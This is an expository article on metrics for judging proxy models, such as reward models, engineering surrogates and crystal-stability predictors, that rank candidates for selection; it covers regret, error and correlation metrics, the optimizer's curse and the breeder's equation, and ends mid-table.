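# Choosing evaluation metrics for proxy models that rank candidates for optimisation

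## What does a search take from a proxy, and how are proxies scored?

A proxy is an easy-to-run model whose scores substitute for a quantity that is difficult or impossible to measure for every option. People use proxies when they can list far more options than they can test. For example, a chemist may have millions of candidate molecules but time to synthesise only a dozen, and a machine learning team may have thousands of possible training settings, each of which takes a full training run to test. The proxy scores every option, and a search keeps those with the best scores. People may then test the selected options directly.

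Before relying on a proxy, users normally compare its scores with the true values on a sample where they know both. Some standard metrics measure how far the scores are from the true values, some measure whether the two rise and fall in proportion, and some measure only whether they put the options in the same order. Which metric matters depends on how the search uses the scores.

### Choosing an answer and choosing a design

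A reward model is a learned proxy that gives a language model's response a single number for its quality. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or an automatic judge has marked one response as the better. The standard statistical form, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

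The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt would change none of the predicted probabilities. Training on pairs therefore does not determine the overall level of a prompt's scores.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on choosing among 16 responses to the same prompt. A small open language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated the responses, and the prompts came from seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, factual recall and other skills. Each reward model scored all 16 responses, and the researchers graded the top-scoring one as if it were the language model's only answer. On a mathematics problem, the true quantity is whether the answer is correct. The researchers could check this against an answer key, which someone using the reward model on new questions would not have.

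Engineers usually call a proxy a surrogate, and use it in place of a slow simulation or experiment. In *Surrogate-Based Real-Time Curbside Management for Ride-Hailing and Delivery Operations*, Vishnoi and Simoni (2023) wanted to tell approaching vehicles where to stop along a 450-metre stretch of road so that they delayed traffic as little as possible. A traffic simulation can calculate the congestion that any set of stopping places would cause. They searched for the best set with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best solutions found so far and recombines them, and so needs a great many evaluations. Run directly on the simulation, the search took between 262 and 601 seconds on average, depending on the scenario, which is too slow for vehicles already on their way. They instead fitted regression models to a few hundred simulated examples and ran the search on the models' predictions.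 Simulating 100 examples took 10 to 20 seconds, and the search took about half a second with the fastest of the accurate models.

In other design work, researchers use the surrogate to shortlist designs for the real test. According to *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), when researchers have only a fixed set of past measurements, they usually send the designs with the highest predicted values, for example the top 128, for true evaluation.

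The same few terms cover all these cases. The **true objective**, written f, is the quantity the search is meant to improve, such as correctness or traffic flow. The **candidate pool** is the set of options among which the proxy selects. **Regret** is the true value of the best candidate in the pool minus the true value of the candidate the proxy selected:

regret = (highest f in the pool) − f(selected candidate)

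If the best of 16 answers deserves 9 marks out of 10 and the selected answer deserves 7, the regret is 2. If the true objective only marks answers right or wrong, regret is 1 when the proxy selects a wrong answer from a pool that contains a correct one, and 0 otherwise, even when all 16 answers are wrong.

Two features of regret affect how people can use it. As Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, point out, nobody can see it without measuring true values, which is the expense that the proxy was supposed to avoid. It is also relative to a pool. Ye and Zhang (2026), in *PruneShift*, study surrogates that decide which parts of a neural network to remove, and they prove that regret within a limited pool can never exceed regret over all feasible options. Positive regret in the pool therefore shows that a better option exists, but zero regret does not show that the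 search has found the best option there is. (Their true objective is a loss, where lower is better, so they subtract the other way round.)

### What different searches use

The 16-answer task is an instance of best-of-n, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the outcome depends only on the ranks of the scores. Doubling every score, adding 100 or taking exponentials leaves the same response on top. The paper therefore replaces each score with its quantile u, the share of the language model's responses to that prompt that score lower. The winning response's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), whatever scale the reward model uses. A shortlist of the top 128 designs also depends only on the order of the scores.

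Many evolutionary methods also use order alone. They generate a batch of candidates, keep or favour the better ones, and generate the next batch near them. The widely used CMA-ES also adapts the spread and direction of its sampling, and its tutorial, *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), states that the algorithm depends only on the ranking of the values. Such methods behave the same whether the objective is f or f³, an example given in *LM-CMA* (2015). One exception is a relative of CMA-ES covered in *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020). Shifting or rescaling the values does not change its behaviour, but some other increasing transformations do.

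Other searches also depend on the size of the scores. According to *Experimental Comparisons of Derivative Free Optimization Algorithms* (2010), these include classical numerical optimisers such as BFGS and NEWUOA. Plain gradient ascent on a surrogate is another example. It moves a design uphill by a step proportional to the slope of the predicted value, so doubling the scores doubles the steps if the step-size setting stays the same.

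Acceptance thresholds also depend on the size of the scores. Some adaptive versions of best-of-n save computation by drawing responses until one scores above a set level. Adding 1 to every score would make such a search stop sooner without changing the order of the responses. A single threshold is hard to set for reward models, because training on pairs does not fix the overall level of each prompt's scores, so a score of 3 may be excellent for one prompt and ordinary for another. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) converts each score into the estimated probability that a fresh response to the same prompt would score lower, so that a threshold of 0.9 has the same meaning for every prompt.

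Policy gradient training also uses the size of the scores, not just their order. The policy is the model or rule whose outputs someone is trying to improve, and training makes an output more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, the middle output is exactly average and gets no push. With scores of 1, 2 and 9, the order is the same, but the middle output is below average and becomes less likely. GRPO, a common variant, divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which cancels any rescaling but not the effect of uneven spacing. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) removes that effect by replacing the scores with evenly spaced ranks.

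### The metrics

A sample has n candidates, and candidate i has true value yᵢ and proxy score sᵢ. To illustrate the formulas, suppose four designs have true values of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a proxy scores them 2, 1, 5 and 8 respectively.

**Mean absolute error** (MAE) is the average size of the gap between score and true value:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − yᵢ|

The gaps in the example are 1, 1, 1 and 3, so the MAE is 1.5.

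**Mean squared error** (MSE) squares each gap before averaging, which gives large gaps more weight:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

The MSE here is 3. Its square root, the RMSE, is about 1.7 in the original units. Tan and colleagues note that researchers mostly train surrogates by minimising MSE.

**R-squared** compares the squared gaps with the spread of the true values around their own mean ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

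A perfect proxy has an R² of 1, and a proxy that gives every candidate the average true value has an R² of 0. In the example, R² is 1 − 12/10 = −0.2, so by this measure the four scores do worse than predicting 3 for every design. Some authors use the same symbol for the square of the linear correlation, which can never be negative.

**Linear correlation**, or Pearson's coefficient, measures whether scores and true values rise and fall in proportion:

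r = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

"Shape correlation" here means linear correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If the scores and the true values are plotted as two profiles across the candidates, the coefficient is 1 exactly when shifting and stretching one profile makes it coincide with the other. In the example, the coefficient is 16/√300, or 0.92, even though R² is negative. The scores are too high and too widely spread, but they follow the pattern of the true values.

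**Spearman's rank correlation** is the linear correlation of the ranks. Where no two candidates tie, it reduces to a formula in dᵢ, the difference between the two ranks of candidate i:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The example proxy swaps the two worst designs and ranks the rest correctly. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ is 0.8.

**Kendall's rank correlation** looks at every pair of candidates and asks whether the proxy has the two in the right order. With C pairs in the right order and D in the wrong order, and again no ties,

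τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Four designs make six pairs. The proxy orders five of them correctly and one wrongly, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Kendall's coefficient counts each wrongly ordered pair once, while Spearman's squares the difference between each candidate's two ranks, so it penalises a single candidate far out of place more heavily.

**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs in the right order, C / (n(n − 1)/2). In the example it is 5/6, or 0.83. Without ties it equals (1 + τ)/2, so it carries the same information as Kendall's τ, on a scale where random scoring averages 0.5. Vishnoi and Simoni compared their traffic models using a similar measure, a ranking error equal to the number of swapped pairs divided by the square of the number of candidates.

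Pairwise accuracy is practical for reward models because it requires only a label for the better response in each pair, not numerical true values. Reward model benchmarks commonly report this kind of accuracy. Malik and colleagues made the task harder in most of their benchmark by pairing one correct response with three wrong ones and counting a success only when the correct one scored highest. This lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 25%.

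The regret in the example is 0, because the design with the highest score, 8, is also the one with the highest true value.

These metrics can rank two proxies differently on the same data. Li, Xiang and Tan (2019), in *Which Surrogate Works for Empirical Performance Modelling?*, trained proxies to predict how well an optimisation algorithm would perform under 5,940 different settings, and reported RMSE, linear correlation and Spearman's coefficient for each. On one test problem, a Gaussian process (a regression method) had a slightly better RMSE than a random forest (which averages many decision trees), at about 18 million against 21 million, and a slightly better linear correlation, at 0.988 against 0.985, but a much worse Spearman's coefficient, at 0.61 against 0.86. The errors are in the millions because the algorithm did so badly on that problem that the true values were enormous.

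### Which changes to the scores leave each metric alone

The metrics differ most clearly in how they respond to changes in the scores alone. Adding a constant to every score shifts its gap from the true value, which changes the error metrics, but it leaves a correlation unchanged because the mean score moves by the same amount. Multiplying every score by a positive factor also leaves the correlation unchanged, because the factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. An increasing transformation, such as taking the logarithm or square of positive scores, changes the spacing between scores but keeps every rank.

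| Metric | Unchanged by adding a constant? | Unchanged by a positive rescaling? | Unchanged by any increasing transformation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | No | No | No |
| MSE and RMSE | No | No | No |
| R-squared | No | No | No |
| Linear correlation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spearman's rank correlation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kendall's rank correlation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
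| Regret of the top-scoring candidate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Increasing" means strictly increasing throughout, so the higher of two scores stays higher after the transformation. Squaring the four scores in the example gives 4, 1, 25 and 64. The MAE rises from 1.5 to 21 and the linear correlation falls from 0.92 to 0.91, but the last four metrics in the table don't change.

The regret row follows from a short theorem in Tan and colleagues. Suppose the proxy's score is an increasing transformation h of the true objective, so that s(x) = h(f(x)) for every candidate x. Then the proxy and the true objective have the same best candidate:

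1. If x* has the highest true value, then f(x*) ≥ f(x) for every x, hence h(f(x*)) ≥ h(f(x)), and x* also has the highest score.
2. If f(x) < f(x*), then h(f(x)) < h(f(x*)), so no candidate with a lower true value can share the top score.

The second line needs h to be strictly increasing. A proxy that assigns a score of 10 to every design worth more than 4 may never put a pair in the wrong order, but it cannot distinguish a design worth 5 from one worth 50. The theorem also requires the relation to hold for every candidate in the pool. Learned proxies seldom meet that condition exactly, and the theorem does not bound the regret of one that nearly does.

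## How can a proxy with a small average error pick bad candidates?

Suppose five designs have true values of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74. Proxy A scores every design 0.5 too high. Proxy B assigns the five true values in reverse order, so the worst design gets the highest score.

| True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.74 |
| 0.71 | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.72 |
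| 0.73 | 1.23 | 0.71 |
| 0.74 | 1.24 | 0.70 |

Proxy A has an MAE of 0.5 and proxy B has an MAE of 0.024. But a search that keeps the top-scoring design would pick the best design with proxy A and the worst with proxy B. Proxy B's regret is 0.04, the largest possible in this pool, while a random pick would have an average regret of 0.02.

### Level, scale and shape

The two proxies make different kinds of error. The MAE and the mean squared error each combine these into one number, but simple algebra can separate them in the mean squared error. Let σₛ and σᵧ be the standard deviations of the scores and the true values (dividing by n), and let r be their linear correlation.

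1. Split each gap into a part that every candidate shares and a part of its own: sᵢ − yᵢ = (s̄ − ȳ) + [(sᵢ − s̄) − (yᵢ − ȳ)].
2. Square the gaps and average them. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. This leaves (s̄ − ȳ)² plus the average of [(sᵢ − s̄) − (yᵢ − ȳ)]².
3. Expand that average. It equals σₛ² + σᵧ² − 2rσₛσᵧ, which is the same as (σₛ − σᵧ)² + 2σₛσᵧ(1 − r).

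The result is:

MSE = (s̄ − ȳ)² + (σₛ − σᵧ)² + 2σₛσᵧ(1 − r)

The three terms measure errors in level, scale and shape. Proxy A's MSE of 0.25 is all level error. Proxy B has the right mean and the right spread, so its MSE of 0.0008 is all shape error. The MSE of 3 in the previous section's four-design example splits into 1 for level, 1.34 for scale and 0.66 for shape.

Level and scale errors do not change the order of the candidates, so they cannot change which one scores highest. These errors make up 78% of the MSE in the four-design example. Shape error can change the order, but the order stays the same if the scores follow a rising curve instead of a straight line.

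The formula also explains why proxy B's error is so small. A correlation cannot fall below −1, so the shape term is at most 4σₛσᵧ. When the true values and the scores both have a small spread, even a complete reversal of the ranking adds almost nothing to the MSE.

### Candidates that lie closer together than the error

An error of a given size changes the ranking more when the candidates have similar true values. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. One of their examples has three options with equally spaced true values. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, which gives an MAE of about 0.80.

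Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper lists how often the best option gets the highest estimate when the average error stays the same but the gap between neighbouring options changes. With a gap of 0.2, this happens 42% of the time, little better than the 33% expected from a random pick. It happens 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and 98% with a gap of 3.

Whether an MAE is small depends on how much the candidates competing for selection differ. A proxy with an MAE of 1 may look excellent on a pool whose values run from 0 to 100, but it can hardly rank the top 20 candidates if they all lie between 99 and 100.

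However, confusing nearly equal candidates often does little harm. Picking the wrong one of those 20 leaders gives a result at most 1 worse than the best. The mistake matters more if the search is meant to find small differences, or if a small difference decides whether a candidate passes a threshold.

### Pools with few good candidates

Suppose 990 of 1,000 candidates are worth 0 and the other 10 are worth 1. A proxy that predicts 0 for every candidate has an MAE of only 0.01, but it can't rank them because they all tie. Breaking the tie at random picks a good candidate 1% of the time, for an average regret of 0.99.

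Another proxy might score the worthless candidates 0.3 and the good ones 0.6. Its MAE is 0.301, thirty times as large, but it always picks a good candidate.

Training can produce the useless all-zero proxy, because a model that cannot tell the good candidates from the others minimises its MAE by predicting the median true value, which is 0 here. A simple check is to compare the proxy's error with that of a constant prediction. R-squared includes such a comparison, and it is about −0.01 for the all-zero proxy, which correctly suggests that the scores contain no information.

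### Selection favours over-predicted candidates

A candidate can reach the top of a proxy's ranking because it is good or because the proxy has overestimated it. The candidate with the highest score therefore tends to be overestimated. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. It occurs even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each candidate's error averages zero.

The simplest case has several options of equal true value, with independent normal errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures. With three options, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. With ten options it exceeds it by 1.54. The effect weakens as the options move apart, because the best one then wins more often on merit. In the three-option example with different true values, the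 average overestimate is 0.54 when neighbours are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. (The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 because of a mistake in its simulation.)

Ben-Haim's notes also contain a short proof for the general case. Let x̂ be the candidate with the highest score s and x* the one with the highest true value f.

1. Since f(x*) is at least f(x̂), the error at the selected candidate, s(x̂) − f(x̂), is at least s(x̂) − f(x*).
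2. Since s(x̂) is at least s(x*), that quantity is at least s(x*) − f(x*).
3. The last expression is the error at one fixed candidate, which averages zero if the scores are unbiased. The error at the selected candidate must therefore average zero or more.

An error that all candidates share, called a level error, does not have this effect because it leaves their ranking unchanged. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the search selects it. If the errors are always the same, the selected estimate is too high only half the time, and the average overestimate is zero.

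Overestimating the winner is not the same as picking the wrong one. In the example with equal true values the estimates are misleading but the regret is always 0. Ma and Zhao restate a known identity that connects the two:

f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − s(x*)] + [s(x*) − s(x̂)] + [s(x̂) − f(x̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because x̂ has the highest score. Regret is therefore at most the proxy's underestimate of the best candidate plus its overestimate of the selected one. This bound depends on only those two errors, while the MAE averages the errors over the whole pool.

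Smith and Winkler correct for this by treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior expectation. Suppose all the distributions are normal and every candidate's prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 then shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6, so the second candidate now ranks higher. If every estimate were equally reliable and had the same prior, shrinking would correct the predicted values without changing their order. Ben-Haim points out that the difficulty is knowing where to get the probability distributions.

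### Three theorems on accuracy and selection

Ma and Zhao prove three results about how far a proxy's accuracy and the quality of its selections can diverge. Their first theorem is that a proxy can have an R-squared arbitrarily close to 1 and still select a worst-possible candidate. For example, suppose there are 1,000 candidates, half worth 1 and half worth 0. The proxy scores all of them perfectly except for one worthless candidate, which it scores 1.1. R-squared is 0.995 and the MAE is 0.0011, but the search picks that candidate, so the regret is 1.

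The theorem also covers the opposite case, in which a proxy has a low R-squared but selects well. If two candidates have true values of 0 and 1 and a proxy scores them 0 and 11, R-squared is −199, yet the search picks the better one. A high R-squared is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a good selection.

The second theorem gives two proxies with the same MSE, one with zero regret and one with the largest possible regret. Suppose one of 100 candidates is worth 1 and the others are worth 0.

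- One proxy is wrong by 0.2 on every candidate, in either direction. The good candidate scores at least 0.8 and the others score at most 0.2, so the search finds it.
- The other proxy is exactly right on 99 candidates but gives a worthless one a score of 2, so the search selects that one.

Both proxies have the same MSE, 0.04. The MAE is misleading here because it is lower for the proxy that fails (0.02) than for the one that succeeds (0.2).

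The third theorem describes how the optimizer's curse grows with the number of candidates, N. If the errors average zero and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution of scale σ (a "sub-Gaussian" condition), the expected overestimate of the selected candidate is at most 2σ√(ln N). Ma and Zhao show that this rate of growth can occur, using equally good candidates with independent normal errors. In that case, the expected overestimate is at least (1 − 1/e) σ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. This lower bound also grows in proportion to √(ln N) for large pools.

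Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises √(ln N) by only 41%. For these equally good candidates, the lower limit rises from about 2σ to 3σ. Screening more candidates therefore makes the winning score less trustworthy, but this theorem alone does not show that it makes the selection worse, because the regret in the construction is zero.

All three theorems show what can happen, and the first two rely on errors placed where they do the most harm. Ma and Zhao's experiments show that the placement varies in practice. They trained a classifier on breast-cancer data with all 576 combinations of settings, so they knew every true value, then fitted proxies to part of the results. Two linear proxies fitted in the same way each overestimated about a quarter of randomly drawn combinations by more than 5% of the full range of values. In pools of 1,000 random draws, one proxy never overestimated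 its top-scoring combination by that much, and the other always did.

### A limit on the largest error

There is a reply to these theorems on behalf of accuracy. If no candidate's error exceeds ε in either direction, regret cannot exceed 2ε. Ye and Zhang prove this for a loss, and the proof for a true objective to be maximised takes three steps:

1. The selected candidate's true value is at least its score minus ε.
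2. Its score is at least the score of the best candidate, or the search would have selected that one instead.
3. The best candidate's score is at least its true value minus ε.

Combining these inequalities gives f(x̂) ≥ f(x*) − 2ε. So if the best candidate beats every other by more than 2ε, the proxy must select it. Both results hold regardless of how the errors arose or whether they are independent.

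For proxy B in the five-design example, the largest error is 0.04, so the bound is 0.08, while the actual regret is 0.04. For proxy A, the bound is 1, which is true but useless. Subtracting 0.5 from all of proxy A's scores removes the level error without changing the selection, and reduces both the largest error and the bound to 0. Any increasing transformation can be applied to the scores before computing the bound, because it also leaves the selection unchanged.

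The average error also limits regret, but much more weakly. Regret is at most the sum of two candidates' errors, which cannot exceed the sum of all N errors, or N times the MAE. For 1,000 candidates and an MAE of 0.01, this limit is 10, which is uninformative if true values run from 0 to 1, because regret then cannot exceed 1 anyway. The limit is hard to improve without further assumptions. In the example for the first theorem, the limit is 1.1 and the regret is 1.

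Like regret, the largest error is generally unknown until someone has measured every candidate. A random test of 50 candidates out of 1,000 would miss a single badly overestimated one 95% of the time. A bound for one pool also does not cover candidates that a search generates outside it.

### False positives in the search for stable crystals

Materials scientists use proxies to find new crystals that are stable enough to be worth making. The usual reference is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical simulation that is cheaper than an experiment but still slow. Many machine learning models predict a compound's formation energy, its energy relative to the pure elements, but stability depends on whether the compound has lower energy than the competing compounds that the same elements could form. Researchers measure this as the distance to the "convex hull", the boundary formed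 by the most stable known combinations. A crystal on or below the hull counts as stable.

Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues (2020), in *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies*, compared how well models of the time predicted formation energy and stability. They used 85,014 compositions from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated properties. Formation energies deviated from their mean by 0.95 electronvolts (eV) per atom on average, but the energy differences that decide stability deviated by only 0.12. Most of the models that worked from the chemical formula predicted formation energy about as accurately as DFT matches experiment. But four of the five published ones had errors of roughly 0.10 to 0.14 eV per atom on the energy differences that decide stability, about as large as the average deviation of those differences.

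As a result, 25% to 38% of the compounds that these models predicted to be stable were not. In a harder test, the researchers removed 267 lithium–manganese oxides, 9 of them stable, from the training data. The models predicted the formation energies of these oxides more accurately than those of the full dataset. Even so, the model that found the most stable oxides found only 3 of the 9, along with 24 false positives.

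When the researchers trained the models directly on stability instead, every model classified all 267 compounds as unstable. The models were all-zero proxies in practice, correct for 97% of the compounds but identifying none of the stable ones.

DFT has errors compared with experiment, but similar compounds tend to share them, so they largely cancel when researchers compare those compounds. Bartel and colleagues use a diagram to show that raising every compound's energy by the same amount preserves their relative stability, while shifting each by a random amount of the same average size does not. The machine learning models' errors also cancelled to some extent, but not enough.

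The benchmark Matbench Discovery tests models on a search of this kind. In *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) used each model to identify the stable crystals in a set of about 215,000 hypothetical ones, about 15% of which were stable according to DFT. Some of their results are below.

| Model | MAE (eV per atom) | Share of predicted-stable crystals that are stable | Share of stable crystals found |
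|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.124 | 15% | 23% |
| Voronoi random forest | 0.148 | 24% | 54% |
| CGCNN | 0.138 | 44% | 61% |
| CGCNN+P | 0.113 | 39% | 69% |
| ALIGNN | 0.093 | 49% | 67% |
| M3GNet | 0.075 | 44% | 80% |
| CHGNet | 0.063 | 51% | 76% |
| eSEN-30M-MP | 0.033 | 80% | 86% |

The baseline's MAE comes from predicting the average value for every crystal, and its other two figures come from assigning labels at random. Predicting the average gives a smaller MAE than the Voronoi random forest or CGCNN, although it cannot rank crystals and both models beat random labels. CGCNN+P adds slightly distorted versions of known crystals to CGCNN's training data, which reduced the MAE but increased the share of false positives. Riebesell and colleagues explain that its predictions cluster more tightly around the stability boundary, where even a small error can put a crystal on the wrong side.

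The benchmark's preprint, *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023), uses the name "triangle of peril" for the region where a model's average error is larger than the crystal's distance from that boundary. At 0.2 eV per atom from the boundary, all the models were also more likely to misclassify an unstable crystal as stable than the reverse. The researchers suspect that this is because the training data contain an unusually high share of stable materials. Each false positive can waste a simulation or laboratory time.

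A search that tests only the top of the list avoids many of the false positives, because they accumulate near the stability boundary. Of all the crystals that the preprint's best model predicted to be stable, 77% were stable, compared with about 97% of the 10,000 it ranked as most stable. Weaker models gained less. For the Voronoi random forest, the share rose from 24% to about 38%.

Newer models have smaller errors and far fewer false positives. On Matbench Discovery's leaderboard in November 2026, the leading models had MAEs of about 0.017 to 0.018 eV per atom, and around 93% of the crystals they predicted to be stable were stable. Across the leaderboard, models with a lower MAE usually produce fewer false positives, but not always. Nequip-OAM-L has an MAE of 0.022 eV per atom, and 89% of the crystals it predicts to be stable are stable. ORB v2 MPA has a larger MAE, 0.028, but is correct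 for 92% of the crystals it predicts to be stable. Nequip-OAM-L finds more of the stable crystals, so the better choice depends on whether false positives or missed crystals matter more.

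## How much improvement does a given correlation buy?

An error metric does not show how much a search will gain by using a proxy. Linear correlation does, at least in one idealised case. Suppose the scores and true values have a joint normal distribution: both follow bell curves, the average true value rises in a straight line with the score, and the scatter around that line is normal and equally wide everywhere. Best-of-n then beats a random pick by an average of

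gain = r × σ × e(n)

Here r is the linear correlation, σ is the standard deviation of the true values, and e(n) is the average maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

### Deriving the formula

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, prove the formula in four steps:

1. Convert each score to a standard scale, z, by subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. This does not change which candidate wins.
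2. Among candidates with a standardised score of z, the average true value is μ + rσz, where μ is the average over all candidates. This is a property of the joint normal distribution.
3. The candidates are independent, so the losers' scores carry no further information about the winner's true value. If the highest standardised score is z_max, the winner's expected true value is μ + rσz_max.
4. Over many pools, z_max averages e(n). A random pick averages μ, so the average gain is rσe(n).

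For two candidates, e(n) is exactly 1/√π, or about 0.56. For larger pools it comes from numerical integration, and it never exceeds √(2 ln n). The table gives the gains when the true values have a standard deviation of 10.

| Candidates, n | e(n) | Gain with r = 0.5 | Gain with r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 8.8 | 10.6 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 10.3 | 12.4 |
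| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 | 19.4 |

With 16 candidates, improving the proxy from r = 0.5 to r = 0.6 raises the gain from 8.8 to 10.6. Doubling the pool to 32 with the weaker proxy raises it almost as much, to 10.3. With larger pools, improving the proxy helps more than doubling the pool, because raising r by a fifth raises the gain by a fifth at any n, while each doubling of n adds less than the one before. The weaker proxy needs about 37 candidates to match the better one with 16, and more than 400 to match it with 100.

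A perfect proxy would give an average gain of σe(n), so the average regret is (1 − r)σe(n). For a fixed r below 1, a larger pool therefore increases both the gain and the regret, so the search finds better candidates but falls further short of the best one available.

The formula also shows how large the optimizer's curse can be. If each score is the true value plus an independent normal error, with σ = 10 and r = 0.5, the scores have a standard deviation of 20. On average, the top-scoring candidate of 16 scores 35.3 above the mean, but its true value is only 8.8 above the mean, so three quarters of its apparent advantage is error.

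### Breeding and hiring

The second step of the proof is much older than best-of-n. Spearman (1904) attributed it to Francis Galton and illustrated it with body measurements. If a group of people all have arms k standard deviations longer than average, their legs will on average be r times k standard deviations longer than average.

Plant and animal breeders call the full formula the breeder's equation. *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* gives the response to selection as the product of selection intensity, accuracy and the standard deviation of breeding values. A breeding value is the genetic worth of a plant or animal as a parent, and accuracy is the correlation between true and estimated breeding values. Breeders usually keep a group instead of a single winner, so the selection intensity is the group's average standardised score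 instead of e(n). It is about 1.76 when they keep the top 10%. The same replacement adapts the formula to a shortlist of designs.

*Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes* credits the statistician William Cochran with the main mathematical results behind the equation. It also warns that the equation strictly applies only within a single population where the correlation is the same throughout. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* points out that selection disturbs the normal distribution, so the assumption of normality no longer holds after the first round of selection.

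*The Utility of Selection for Military and Civilian Jobs* (Zeidner and Johnson, 1989) describes how the formula settled a disagreement in personnel selection about how accurate a hiring test must be. In 1928, Clark Hull rated tests by how much they reduced the error in predicting a person's job performance. By his index, 1 − √(1 − r²), a test with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the error by only 13%, and halving the error takes a correlation of 0.87. Hull observed that most tests fell in a "zone of low forecasting efficiency".

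Hubert Brogden, a US Army researcher, showed in 1946 that a test's correlation equals the share of the possible gain it achieves, so a test with a correlation of 0.5 produces half the improvement of perfect selection. Zeidner and Johnson also quote a later explanation by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who traced the older approach to surveying and astronomy, where the aim is an accurate number. Someone choosing between people needs accuracy only where it improves the choice. The same reasoning applies to judging a proxy by its MAE, which counts errors whether or not they affect which candidates are chosen.

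Brogden's result does not require normal distributions. Brogden (1949), in *A new coefficient*, defined selective efficiency as

S = (mean of the selected group − mean of all) / (mean of the best possible group − mean of all)

where each mean is of true values and the best possible group has the same size as the selected one. In his worked example, 51 people average 4.00, the 12 selected average 4.91 and the best 12 average 6.02, so S is 0.45. S equals r at every cutoff if the average true value rises in a straight line with the score and the two distributions have the same shape. Otherwise, users can still calculate S directly.

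These conditions can fail badly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found that a language model judge with an overall correlation of 0.47 achieved only 21% of the possible gain when choosing among four responses. Heavy-tailed errors also break the straight-line condition, because the highest scores may then mostly reflect large errors.

Even when the formula holds, errors in its inputs compound. John Hunter estimated that hiring strictly by ability test would raise the output of workers placed by the US Employment Service by about 35% of their average wage. He used a correlation of 0.5, a standard deviation of output equal to 40% of wages, and a selection intensity of 1.76. In *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, a National Academies committee preferred 0.2, 20% and 1.40, which give 5.6%. The largest reduction in any input was 60%, but the product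 fell by 84%.

The committee also noted that the formula measures gain over random selection. If an employer already has a method with a correlation of 0.1 and a new procedure raises this to 0.3, the employer's gain depends only on the difference of 0.2. Correlations also don't add up when people combine predictors. Two unrelated predictors with correlations of 0.1 and 0.3 have a combined correlation of only about 0.32, even with the best weighting.

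### From correlation to pairwise accuracy

In the joint normal case, the linear correlation determines the pairwise accuracy:

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Lee and colleagues derive this from a formula that William Sheppard published in 1899. A geometric argument gives the same result:

1. Take two random candidates and subtract one's true value and score from the other's. The two differences are jointly normal, have a mean of zero and still have correlation r.
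2. Rescale both differences to a standard deviation of 1. They then behave like U and rU + √(1 − r²)Z, where U and Z are independent standard normal variables.
3. Plot U and Z as a point on a plane. It is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The true difference is positive on one side of a line through the centre, and the score difference is positive on one side of a second line. The angle between the lines is arccos(r).
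4. The proxy orders the pair wrongly when the point falls in one of the two wedges where the signs differ. These take up a share arccos(r)/π of all directions. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

The rank correlations have similar formulas in this case. Kendall's coefficient is (2/π) arcsin(r), and Spearman's is (6/π) arcsin(r/2).

| Linear correlation (share of the possible gain) | Spearman | Kendall | Pairwise accuracy |
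|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 56% |
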